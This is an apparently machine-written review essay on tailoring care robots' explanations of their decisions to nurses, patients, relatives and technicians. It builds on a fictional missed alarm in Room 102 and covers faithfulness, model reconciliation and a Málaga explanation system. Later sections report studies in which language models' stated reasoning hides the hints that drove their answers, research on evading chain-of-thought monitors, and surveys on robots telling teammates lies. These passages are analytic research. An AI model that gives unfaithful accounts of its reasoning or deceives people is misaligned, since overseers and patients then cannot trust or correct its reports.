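# Explaining Care Robots' Decisions to Clinicians, Caregivers and Patients

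## Care robots, their decisions and the people who ask about them

A care robot supports patients, older or disabled people, or those who look after them, through physical help, monitoring or conversation. Some care robots only go where a person steers them, while others decide on their own whether to raise an alarm, which patient to visit first or when to give up on a blocked corridor. When such a decision surprises someone, or someone gets hurt, people ask why. A nurse on a night shift and a manufacturer's technician can ask the same question but need quite different answers.

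### What care robots do today

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technology into five overlapping categories. Socially assistive robots talk with people, keep them company and encourage them. Assistive robots, such as robotic arms, smart wheelchairs and exoskeletons, give physical help. Teleoperated robots let a clinician or carer steer them around a ward from a distance, often to hold a video call at the bedside. Service robots carry medicines or disinfect rooms. Ambient intelligence systems use cameras, radar, pressure mats and wearable sensors to monitor for risks. Strictly speaking, these systems are not robots, but robots in care homes often use their signals.

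That survey includes PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, and ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people at home. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) names two commercial examples for hospitals, Moxi and Lio. Moxi fetches supplies and carries laboratory samples in the United States, and has made more than 150,000 trips for pharmacy staff. Lio has an arm and a voice, opens doors and reminds patients to take their medicine. Care providers in Germany and Switzerland have tried it, some for over a year.

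A care robot makes a decision when its own software picks an act from several open alternatives and no person settles the matter at that moment. Not sounding an alarm can also be a decision, if the software could have sounded one. Much of what these robots do does not meet this definition. When a doctor drives a telepresence robot into a room, for example, the doctor makes the decision. *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions* (Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan, 2020) uses a ten-level scale of autonomy from the automation researcher Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the computer acts only if a human approves, so the explanation comes before the act and helps the person decide whether to approve it. At level 8, the computer acts first and informs the human only if asked. A withheld alarm falls at level 8, but there may be no one who knows to ask about it.

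### Three ways to produce behaviour

The oldest way to control a robot's behaviour is to write rules by hand, such as "if the person on camera is lying on the floor, raise the alarm". Larger sets of rules often take the form of a state machine, in which the robot is always in one named state (patrolling, charging, paused) and fixed conditions move it to another. A behaviour tree is similar, but the software repeatedly runs through a branching list of conditions and actions and starts whichever action the conditions allow. If the software records which rule fired and the value of each condition at that moment, an explanation can simply quote that record.

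A planner starts from a goal and an engineer's model of what each action requires and changes. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, usually an efficient one. An explanation can then draw on the goal, the model, the chosen plan and the alternatives that were less efficient or failed. These help answer questions such as "why this corridor and not the other one?", but the answer is only as good as the model. If the map omits a newly parked linen trolley, the explanation will omit it too.

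Learned models get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. People can inspect a model's input, its output and the very large set of numbers that connects them, but no one can read those numbers as a reason. Attribution methods can estimate which parts of the input most influenced a given output, which is useful but doesn't fully explain it. Language models are learned models too, and care robots are beginning to use them for both conversation and control. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) describes ARI, a humanoid robot on trial in a Paris geriatric day hospital. Its developers replaced a dialogue system based on rules and retrieved answers with a language model of 13 billion parameters. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests language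 models that must carry out instructions in a simulated hospital room using a fixed list of robot skills. When someone asks a language model why it chose an action, it gives a fluent reply, but there is no guarantee that the reply describes what produced the choice.

Most working robots mix these methods. In *Understandable Robots*, a doctoral research proposal, Kumar (2021) uses the common labels: reactive robots respond to changes around them, deliberative robots plan ahead, and hybrid robots do both. The mixture matters for explanation. One hospital patrol robot raises a closed-door alarm when its path planner finds no way from the corridor into the room. It does not look for the door itself, so a wheelchair parked in the doorway could presumably set off the same alarm. The robot would report that the door was closed, when it had only failed to find a path.

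### A missed alarm in Room 102

The following case is fiction, but its robot closely resembles that same patrol robot, which nursing staff used in a Spanish intermediate-care centre.

Shortly after three in the morning, a care robot on a ward for older patients with bone and joint conditions stops in Room 102 and scans it with a thermal camera. A frail 86-year-old woman, eleven days after a hip operation, is standing alone beside her bed. The robot raises no alarm and moves on to the next room. Twenty minutes later, the night nurse finds the woman on the floor with a broken wrist.

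A learned model in the robot's software found a body in the image and marked its hips and shoulders. A rule compared their height with the floor and assigned the label "standing". Staff had switched on the not-in-bed alarm for this room, so the robot then checked whether the patient was alone. It counted one person in the picture and estimated from the Bluetooth signal strength of the nurse's phone that a nurse was three metres away. The rule for this alarm requires that the patient be alone in the picture and that no nurse be near, and the second condition failed. The distance estimate was correct, but the nurse was in Room 103, on the other side of a wall.

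According to the published description, the real robot sounds the alarm if the person is alone in the room or if no nurse is near. The invented robot requires both conditions, which makes this miss possible. Both robots send pictures to staff phones only when an alarm goes off, and neither stores them. There is therefore no picture of Room 102, only a log entry with the time, the room, the posture label, the head count and the distance. The question is realistic. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) includes "Why didn't the robot raise the alarm in room 102?" among its sample questions for a hospital patrol robot.

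### Explanation, faithfulness, plausibility

Setchi and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as a set of statements containing facts, beliefs, rules, context, causes and possible consequences. But explaining a robot's decision mainly means saying why it did, or did not do, one particular thing. A leaflet on how the robot works is useful background, but it doesn't explain what happened in Room 102.

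Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the decision. "The nurse's phone was three metres away, and the robot holds this alarm back when a nurse is near" is a faithful explanation. "It was too dark for the camera" sounds reasonable but is unfaithful, because a thermal camera does not need light. An entirely faithful account of the software can still leave out the wall, which played no part in the robot's decision, although anyone investigating the fall would want to hear about it first. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, describe explanations as inherently incomplete approximations of the decision process, so faithfulness is a matter of degree.

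Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds, whether or not it is faithful. Papagni and Koeszegi make plausibility the goal of an explanation. They argue that people trying to make sense of an event look more for a story that might be true than for the one that is true, and that an explanation succeeds when the parties agree, in their particular context, that it is plausible. This seems fine for one of their own examples, a library robot that recommends a book, but it looks much worse on a hospital ward. The daughter, the nurse and the ward manager could all agree that darkness explains the miss, and somebody would install a night light, but the robot would stay silent again the next time a nurse was working next door.

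Comprehensibility is how well the intended listener can understand and use an explanation. Measuring it requires a test, because people misjudge their own understanding. In the study of the Spanish patrol robot, staff answered six multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and rated their own understanding of it on a seven-point scale. The two measures diverged during the deployment.

Tailoring means changing the content, detail, wording or timing of an explanation to suit its audience. Replacing "Bluetooth signal strength" with "your phone" makes an explanation only slightly less faithful, but omitting a cause may make it much less so. An early description of tailoring for a care robot omits a cause.

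### The dentures on the table

In 2020, Setchi and colleagues illustrated the problem with a hypothetical scenario. An older person with early dementia is getting ready for a family visit and mumbling unclearly. The robot considers possible causes, including tiredness, drink, migraine and stroke, but finds none convincing because the person has taken their medication, is smiling and looks well. It then notices dentures on the table, works out whose they are, and asks slowly and in simple words whether the person wants them. When the person looks confused, the robot explains, "You need your dentures to talk with your family." It can also give everyone present a longer explanation that covers the unclear speech, the healthy appearance, the dentures, their owner and the coming conversation. Setchi and colleagues judge the short version more suitable for the person with dementia.

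Both versions leave out the possibility of a stroke. The person with dementia can probably do without it, but a doctor would need it, since sudden trouble with speech is a classic sign of stroke and the robot dismissed that possibility largely because of a smile. The scenario has no doctor, only the person, friends and family, a caregiver and the robot, and all the people in it can have the same long text. It therefore varies the length of the explanation but hardly addresses which steps a given listener needs. Setchi and colleagues do name this as the research challenge, asking what a robot should explain at each level of autonomy and how it should explain it to different individuals.

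### Six people, one question

In the case of Room 102, at least six people have reason to ask why there was no alarm.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What they could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Night nurse | Can I rely on the robot for the rest of this shift? Did my phone or my settings silence it? | Look in on the high-risk rooms in person; change the settings |
| Geriatrician | How often is she up at night, and how steady is she? | Reassess her risk of falling; change her medication or supervision |
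| Patient | Is that machine watching me? Would it have fetched someone? | Ring the bell next time; accept or refuse the monitoring |
| Daughter | Did anyone know that she was up? Would a person have noticed? | Ask for closer supervision; complain |
| Technician | Which component produced which value, and which condition failed? | Make the rule take account of walls; check other wards for the same fault |
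| Accident investigator | What happened in what order, who chose the rule, and who knew its weakness? | Establish causes; recommend changes; inform those who judge the conduct of others |

These entries are based on each person's position in the story, not on a survey, though published work supports several of them. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, care staff and clinicians need insights they can act on rather than raw data, while families want reassurance without a loss of privacy. *Beyond Detection* (2025) cites a survey in which older patients said they left their beds without help because they did not want to burden the staff and were embarrassed to receive help. A patient who feels that way may be glad the robot kept quiet, and may want to know how to keep it quiet. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) raised the investigator's concern, asking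 whether the manufacturer, the hospital, the therapist or the programmer would be liable for an injury. This is a question about accountability, which means having to justify one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

The six differ in what they know as well as how much. Papagni and Koeszegi separate domain experts, most of whom train with a robot before using it, from non-experts, who include users in caregiving. The geriatrician, who is an expert on falls but knows little about Bluetooth, fits neither group. Papagni and Koeszegi add that an explanation a novice can understand should also be understandable to more practised users. That is probably right, but a technician who understands "a nurse was near" still cannot use it to repair the robot.

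Readers also differ in how much time they have. The nurse reads an explanation on a phone, on a ward where three or four people may cover the night, while the investigator has weeks. Kumar suggests fast explanations for rescue work, accurate ones for surgery, and perhaps long and very detailed ones for an older adult who is using a social robot and is in no hurry. But in the dentures scenario, an older adult with dementia seems to need a short, simple explanation, so age alone is a poor guide to length.

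People also differ in which causes they can act on. The nurse can change a room's settings tonight, and the technician can get the rule rewritten. The daughter can't change anything herself, so she has to persuade someone who can. Participants in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* insisted that caregivers should remain responsible for decisions affecting patients' health, which is hard when a caregiver never learns that the robot made a decision.

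Not everyone who asks may be entitled to the full answer. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that clinicians may ask for detailed monitoring data where residents want strict limits on recording and sharing. In Room 102, the faithful explanation discloses where a member of staff was standing and that the patient was out of bed at three in the morning, which her daughter may have no right to know without the patient's consent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that robots pass on only the time, severity and a short rationale for each event, and that the system log who saw what and when. Their examples of events are a possible fall, a missed medication prompt and a failed docking. This approach protects residents and nurses, but a system limited to those events would pass on nothing about an alarm that the robot withheld.

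Cognitive impairment changes the task more than any of these. The usual advice is to use short prompts, large type and clear confirmation phrases, but trials can easily leave out the patients who most need such help. Blavette and colleagues' Paris trial of ARI included 65 patients and 32 informal caregivers, but it admitted only patients who scored above 10 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognitive function on which lower scores indicate severe impairment. If the woman in Room 102 has dementia, she may not remember standing up, and the explanation will in practice go to her daughter, who may well want more alarms even though her mother wants fewer.

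## Theory: how far faithfulness and comprehensibility conflict

Each person who asks about Room 102 can use only part of the full explanation. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much an explainer can leave out, round off or change before an explanation stops being faithful, and research on robots borrows heavily from both fields.

### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

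A contrastive explanation answers "why did P happen rather than Q?", where Q is what the questioner expected. Miller calls Q the foil. People often don't state the foil, and one event can have several. The night nurse wants to know why the robot stayed silent instead of sounding the alarm. The daughter may be asking why a machine, rather than a person, looked in on her mother at three in the morning. If so, an explanation about Bluetooth won't answer her question.

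The answer to a contrastive question only has to name what separates the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) follows the philosopher Peter Lipton and uses bird identification as an example. If someone asks why a bird is not a magpie, mentioning its beak, feathers and feet doesn't help, because magpies have those too. A good answer mentions the white colouring and larger wingspan that a magpie would have. *Explainable AI* (2017) also draws on Lipton, noting that an explainer can answer such a question completely without knowing every cause of the event. A short answer is therefore not necessarily less faithful, since it may fully answer a narrow question.

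Even so, several causes may make the difference, and people usually pick one or two of them. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence the choice. Explanations are social because explainers tailor them to what they think the listener already believes. He adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If someone told the daughter that the robot misses one such event in a hundred, she would still ask why it missed this one.

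All this describes how people explain things, and their explanations are not especially truthful. A robot that copied their habits would copy their biases too. A designer can use Miller's account to decide what form an explanation should take, but needs another way to ensure that its content is true.

### Correcting the listener's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that considers both the shape of an explanation and its truth, and *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) develops it. Chakraborti and colleagues objected that planning software explained its plans in terms of its own model, as a "soliloquy". Such an explanation may suit the engineer who built the system, but most listeners have a different picture of the task.

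The method starts from the robot's model, R, which consists of the starting facts, the goal, and the cost, requirements and effects of each action. The robot's plan, p, is the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal in R. The method also uses a second model, H, which is the robot's estimate of what the listener thinks R is. If p is impossible in H, or if H contains a lower-cost plan, the listener has reason to ask why the robot chose p.

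The software breaks the differences between R and H into single facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It then searches for a set of corrections, E, that satisfies this condition:

cost of p in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in (H + E)

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the listener's model, H, after which the listener can't think of anything better that the robot could have done. Each correction may add a fact to H or delete one, but it must bring H closer to the robot's model, R, so the robot can't assert anything that R contradicts.

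Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, travels and puts the block down. Tucking the arm looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know about the design. If the observer is told only that moving requires a tucked arm, the plan becomes the best one available given what they know. They still don't know that Fetch must also lower its torso to move, or that tucking the arm does this, but they don't need either fact to make sense of the plan.

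*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) matches the method to Miller's three properties. The foil is any other plan that the listener's model allows, the corrections depend on what the listener believes, and the search keeps only the few corrections that are necessary.

A minimal explanation can fail when the observer learns more about the robot. Suppose the observer reads in the manual that Fetch must also crouch before moving. Not knowing that tucking the arm makes Fetch crouch, the observer expects a separate crouching step, and the plan looks wrong again even though the explanation contained nothing false. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind, the minimally monotonic explanation, which no further correction from the robot's model can overturn. For Fetch it has two parts: moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm produces one. They compare this with doctors,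 who tell patients less than they tell colleagues but must keep what they say consistent as treatment goes on.

The stricter explanation adds surprisingly little length, at least in their tests. These covered twelve planning problems in which the listener's model differed from the robot's by five or ten facts. The two kinds of explanation were equally long in eight problems, and in the other four the stricter one needed one to three more corrections. The problems were standard puzzles with facts deleted at random, so results on a ward could be quite different. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. In a separate test with ten differences, the search for a minimal explanation took almost two hours on two of four block-stacking problems.

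Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the method on people, using maps of a disaster site. Twelve participants explained a robot's route to a teammate with an out-of-date map, and most of their explanations included every difference between the maps. Another 10 participants, told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal explanations. So people don't always select as sparingly as Miller's account might suggest. In a second study, 27 participants judged whether a route was the best one, and those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. But about 40% of the time, participants didn't ask for one when the theory predicted that the route would puzzle them. The method also assumes that the listener can plan as well as the computer, an assumption that a nurse on a night shift may not meet.

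### Three explanations of one silence

Sreedharan and colleagues built the method for plans but note that it applies to other kinds of decision. For an alarm rule, the test is whether silence follows from the listener's corrected model. At least six things help to explain why no alarm from Room 102 reached anyone:

- The not-in-bed alarm sounds only if no nurse is near, even when the patient is alone in the picture.
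- "Near" depends on the distance to the nurse's phone, whatever room the phone is in.
- Three metres counts as near.
- The robot measured three metres at the moment of the scan.
- The nurse was in Room 103, on the other side of a wall.
- The robot scanned once, moved on and sent no message about the alarm it had withheld.

Suppose the nurse believes that the alarm sounds whenever the patient is up and nobody else is in view. She needs to learn both that the robot holds the alarm back when a nurse is nearby and that it detects this from her phone. The first fact alone wouldn't explain why the alarm stayed silent, because she would take "nearby" to mean in the room, and she wasn't there. With only the second, she wouldn't see what her phone has to do with the alarm. The smallest sufficient explanation is "The robot holds this alarm back when your phone is within a few metres, even if you're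 in another room."

If the patient has no dementia and thinks the robot calls someone when she gets up with no nurse beside her, she already has roughly the right rule and needs only one correction: "The robot detected a nurse close to you, so it didn't call."

The technician knows the rule, the cut-off and the use of Bluetooth, but not what happened that night, so one correction is again enough: "Condition 'no nurse near' failed; nearest phone 3 m."

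| Cause | Nurse | Patient | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby nurse holds the alarm back | Told | Already supposes it | Already knows |
| Nearness depends on the phone, not the room | Told | Left out | Already knows |
| Three metres counts as near | Told roughly | Left out | Already knows |
| The robot measured three metres | Can work it out | Told, without the figure | Told |
| The nurse was behind a wall | Already knows | Left out | Left out |
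| One scan, and no message | Left out | Left out | Already knows |

The technician's version is the most exact and the most likely to leave the fault in place. A nurse three metres away would normally be in the same room, so the technician could conclude that the robot behaved correctly and close the case. Model reconciliation can't prevent this because, as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge, a robot can explain only in terms of its own model, and this robot's model contains no walls. The nurse's explanation mentions the other room only because her own model included a condition about rooms, which the robot had to delete. Someone other than the robot has to add the wall to the technician's explanation.

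### Leaving out, rounding off and making up

These explanations leave out causes, and the nurse's version also rounds the cut-off to "a few metres", but none of them is false. People often call omission, rounding and outright invention "simplifying", but they carry different risks.

Omitting causes from an explanation trades some faithfulness for comprehensibility, because a listener's time and memory are limited and every added cause makes the others harder to take in. In some of Sreedharan and colleagues' test domains, the explanations contained about a fifth of the full list of differences, and few listeners would want the rest.

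An omission misleads when the listener fills the gap with something false that matters. "The robot picked up a nurse close to you" is true, but the patient may well picture a nurse at the door who saw her standing there and did nothing. If her daughter then complains about that nurse, the explanation has harmed someone who did nothing wrong. The explanation fails the monotonicity test because it stops making sense to the patient once she learns that the nurse was in Room 103, behind a wall and not with her. A better version is hardly longer: "A nurse was next door, and the robot can't tell next door from here."

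The explanation given to the nurse passes that test but can still mislead her. She may assume that the robot checks again once she walks away from the wall, or that it tells someone when it withholds an alarm. It does neither, but learning this would not make its original silence harder to understand. Monotonicity protects her understanding of the past decision but not her decisions during the rest of her shift. Choosing an explanation therefore also requires considering what the listener will do next and whether knowing an omitted cause would change it.

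An explanation has to give up some faithfulness to be comprehensible only when no exact statement is short enough to use. The alarm rule can be stated exactly in a short form, so a description that gets cases wrong is an avoidable error. The learned model that finds hips and shoulders in a thermal image has no short exact statement, so any readable account of it will match its behaviour only some of the time. The explainer can at least measure and report how often it does.

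An explanation can also avoid falsehood, even when a false statement looks efficient. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) describe a rescuer who takes a roundabout route through an earthquake-damaged building because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. A teammate would have to hear about every blockage to understand the route, while the false claim that one particular door is blocked would satisfy them immediately. But Chakraborti and Kambhampati also give a true explanation that works, which is that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map.

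The sentence is true of the building, but the rescuer may not have chosen the route by reasoning in those terms. Similarly, the remark that the robot can't tell next door from here accurately describes a limit of the software, but the robot didn't use any such statement to make its decision. A patient is no worse off for this, but an investigator needs to know the difference and should also get the recorded conditions.

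### Should the model itself be readable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks that adding explanations to an opaque model is a mistake. She objects mainly to building a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original, so the two must differ on some inputs. If they agree 90% of the time, the user can't tell which tenth of the explanations to distrust.

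An explanation can also match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the output of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation can reproduce a program's predictions using a factor that the program itself does not use. She also criticises saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model relied on. In her example, the map meant to explain why a picture is labelled a husky looks essentially the same as the map for labelling it a flute.

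Rudin recommends models that people can read from the start, and she denies that this usually makes them less accurate. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. This advice suits the alarm rule in Room 102, which no one has any reason to replace with an opaque model. It is harder to follow for the camera, because Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful data. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where it is also harder to say what "interpretable" means.

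Her slogan that explanations "must be wrong" applies to a stand-in model that has to cover every input, but it is too strong for explanations of single decisions. For example, "The no-nurse-near condition failed" explains a decision on one night and leaves out most of the software, yet it is entirely correct. Even a model that a technician can read may mean nothing to a patient, so someone still has to choose the part that answers the patient's question.

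In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg addressed a different confusion. Researchers on language software were asking people to rate explanations and treating high ratings as evidence of faithfulness. But raters can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, since anyone who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg want plausibility and faithfulness evaluated separately, and faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. They also want evidence when designers claim that a model is inherently readable. Rudin's remedy needs such evidence too, because a rule printed in the manual explains the robot's silence only if the robot on the ward runs that rule.

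On the pragmatic view, explaining is something one party does for another, so if the listener understands no more afterwards, nothing has been explained, however accurate the text. Miller's description of explanation as a transfer of knowledge supports this, as does the complaint about soliloquies. A nurse who receives forty lines of log on her phone in the middle of a round cannot use them. Pragmatists go wrong only when they judge an explanation solely by whether it satisfies the listener, as Papagni and Koeszegi come close to doing in their defence of plausibility.

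It seems best to establish first what the explainer can truthfully say, and then to choose from that what the listener can use. Model reconciliation does this by requiring every correction to the listener's model to agree with the robot's model, and searching only among those corrections for a short set.

### Lies for the listener's good

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that without this limit, a robot could explain itself with claims that contradict its own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, what they thought of such behaviour. All of them imagined a search for earthquake victims. One group imagined having a human teammate, another judged a robot's conduct towards a human, and a third imagined having a robot teammate.

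Participants were fairly receptive to the lie about the door, and about 60% approved when the teammate was a robot. When they were told that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot. The true statement about the unconnected blocks was more popular, although participants knew it had played no part in the planning. When one human said it to another, more than half approved and only 15% objected. Support was even stronger when a robot gave or received the statement. Across all the scenarios, which also included other ways of manipulating a teammate, responses clustered at both ends of the scale.

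These results are weak grounds for deciding what a care robot may say, because the participants were not ill, didn't depend on the robot and had not been deceived themselves. The effect of being found out is probably the most relevant result, because patients, relatives and staff talk to one another.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati then compare robots with doctors. A Hippocratic text advises physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that patients should get only as much truth as is good for them. Support for such concealment has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. If a doctor withholds part of the truth, it is unclear what the patient has consented to. Concealment can also cause what the philosopher Sissela Bok calls cumulative harm. A placebo works only while the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust declines as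 people learn about the practice. Losing trust matters more with a robot that a resident meets every day than with a surgeon she meets once.

They also identify a limit to the comparison. Patients tolerate the doctor's greater knowledge and power because they expect to recover and become independent again, and people's relations with machines generally offer nothing like that. They exclude lies that hide mistakes from their discussion, but that is the kind of lie to worry about in Room 102, because "it was too dark for the camera" would protect the hospital and the manufacturer far more than it would comfort the patient.

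The best case for comforting untruths comes from dementia care. Suppose a resident asks when her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming. If staff tell her he is dead, she may hear the news as if for the first time, and she may ask again tomorrow. Ian James and colleagues found in 2006 that nearly all the care staff they surveyed told lies to residents, and proposed guidelines instead of a ban. Under these guidelines, a lie should serve the resident's interests, for instance by easing distress, and everyone should tell it consistently. People with dementia whom Anna Day and colleagues interviewed for a 2011 study accepted some lies on similar terms, though it mattered whether the person would realise they were being lied to. Opponents reply that staff may confuse what is good for the resident with what makes their own work easier, and that a resident who catches a lie loses confidence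 in people she depends on. Many carers try to avoid both lying and breaking the news by asking the resident about her husband without confirming or denying that he is coming.

Little of this applies to a robot's account of its own decisions. The case for lying about the husband is that the truth would renew grief. "Why didn't it call anyone?" has a short, true answer that is not especially painful, and if the woman can't follow all of it, the robot can say less. If the robot told her a soothing falsehood, it would also have to give the staff a true version, and her daughter could easily hear both.

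### When a language model explains itself

An alarm rule leaves a record of which condition failed. A robot that uses a language model to choose its actions may have no such record. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a record.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reports how it reached its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not more likely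 to be faithful. Stronger models have since replaced both, and the percentages may not hold for them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation was clear and plausible but false, although nothing suggests an intention to deceive.

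There is more reason to trust a model's written reasoning on harder tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that a model which can't solve a problem without writing out the steps will reveal much more in them, because it uses them to reach its answer. But a model can follow a hint without mentioning it. The choice to withhold an alarm because a nurse is near is probably closer to following a hint than to solving a hard problem, so a robot's written reasons for it deserve little trust on their own.

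Engineers can check such reasons by changing the inputs, much as Chen and colleagues did. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places the question "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the top rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, where an answer requires working out what would have happened otherwise. If a language model had made the decision in Room 102, an engineer could give it the same scene with the nurse's phone thirty metres away. If the model then raised the alarm, the distance had made a difference, whatever reasons the model wrote down. If it stayed silent, "a nurse was near" would be at best one reason among several. Language models can respond differently to identical inputs, so the engineer would need to run each version several times. The engineer would also need the original inputs.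 With only the log from Room 102 and no picture, an engineer could rerun the alarm decision but not the step that found a standing person in the image.

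## Systems that adapt an explanation to the questioner's role

When a care robot follows written rules, its software can record the conditions it checked. A language model then only has to reword that record for whoever asked, rather than work out why the robot acted. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for robots in retirement homes. The paper prints all 48 explanations from its main experiment and the text the model had to reword, so readers can compare the two.

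Half of the system's training questions came from residents, relatives and technical staff at a retirement home in Málaga. ChatGPT produced the other half by rewording those questions. *An User-Centered Evaluation of Two Socially Assistive Robots* (Jerez, Iglesias and colleagues, 2024) had earlier studied robots in daily use at the home. People there had said that the robot's speech was monotonous, which is one reason to use a language model.

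### Six steps from question to answer

The robot runs on behaviour trees. As it works, its software keeps a causal log, which timestamps each robot event and links it to the conditions that triggered it. Each row also gives the numbers of the earlier rows in which those conditions arose. Galeas and colleagues note that "cause" here means only the conditions in the program that led to the action. It is hard to think of a more faithful record for a robot that runs on rules.

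Their worked example concerns Alberto, a resident who does cognitive therapy on the robot's touch screen. A relative asks about it, and the system answers in six steps:

1. The question comes in: "Why did my father, Alberto, have cognitive therapy today?"
2. Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, classifies the question twice. It matches it to one of 25 types of robot event, in this case the start of cognitive therapy, and it guesses the speaker's role from the wording, in this case family.
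3. The software finds the latest row in the log where therapy started for Alberto. The row lists three conditions: the robot had detected him, he had a session due that day, and it was therapy time.
4. A dictionary, which the developers wrote by hand, turns each entry into a stock phrase, such as "It was the right time for cognitive therapy".
5. The software joins the phrases with "because", "and" and "as a result".
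6. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, rewrites the joined text. The version used has 8 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a robot. Its prompt contains the role, the question and the text, and tells it to "compress the answer with the meaningful information".

The finished answer opens with "I gave your father cognitive therapy because I recognized him" and also includes the scheduled session and the offer of the activity on the screen. It leaves out only one cause, the right time of day, which a relative would take for granted.

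The system uses only direct causes. It could trace the row numbers back to indirect ones, but Galeas and colleagues leave that for later, since a long chain of causes is harder to understand. The system also always uses the most recent matching event. If Alberto had two sessions in a day, it would answer a question about the first with the causes of the second.

A bigger limitation is that the system answers only questions about logged events, and the log may not record when a robot does nothing. In one experiment, a participant playing a relative asked why the robot hadn't reminded their father about a physiotherapy appointment earlier. The experiment tested only whether Rasa recognised the participant's role, so the system never had to answer. The question about Room 102 is also about something the robot didn't do. For the system to answer it, developers would have to log the alarms that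 sounded, every alarm that a rule blocked, and the condition that blocked it.

### What thirty people preferred

For the first experiment, Galeas and colleagues chose four of the robot's actions: asking Alberto for his menu choices, offering him therapy, recognising a man called Jose, and starting to wander. They wrote three versions of a question about each action, as a relative, a resident and a technician might ask it. For each of these twelve questions, the language model wrote four answers, each from a different set of inputs: the causes alone, the causes and the question, the causes and the role, and all three.

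Thirty people then marked the answer they preferred. Most worked in the electronics department of the University of Málaga and had some technical knowledge of programming and robots. They had to imagine what would suit a relative, a resident or a technician, but did not have to be one themselves.

| Input to the language model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Causes, role and question | 71.94% |
| Causes and role | 16.11% |
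| Causes alone | 6.39% |
| Causes and question | 5.56% |

In their conclusion, Galeas and colleagues write that 72% of the participants preferred the version with all three inputs, but 72% is the share of choices (259 out of 360). Their statistical test also treats the choices as independent, although each person made twelve. They admit this, and it hardly matters because the gap is so large.

It matters more that some of the competing explanations were poor. Without the question, the model often failed to identify whom it was addressing. When a relative asked why Alberto had chosen from the menu, one version replied "Good morning, Alberto!" and offered him lunch. The causes-only answer about wandering was the same for every role: "Notified therapist, moving to random locations to perform use case." The model also wrote only one answer for each combination of question and inputs, so a lucky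 or unlucky wording could have changed many votes. The result is good evidence that a language model's input needs to include who is asking and what they asked, but it doesn't show that anyone understood the robot better, since participants weren't tested on their understanding.

In the second experiment, the same thirty people each made up one question in each of the three roles. Rasa identified the role correctly for 76 of the 90 questions, or 84%. It was right for 27 of 30 questions asked as a relative, 24 of 30 asked as a resident and 25 of 30 asked as a technician, and most of its mistakes confused residents with technicians. An earlier passage in the paper gives a range of 83% to 90%, although the table has 80% for residents. The conclusion gives an accuracy of 79%, which does not match any figure in the table.

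Questions from real users may be harder to classify. People asked to imagine being a relative will probably say "my father", and those asked to imagine being a technician will probably say "the system". An actual daughter might ask "What was that about?", which doesn't indicate her role.

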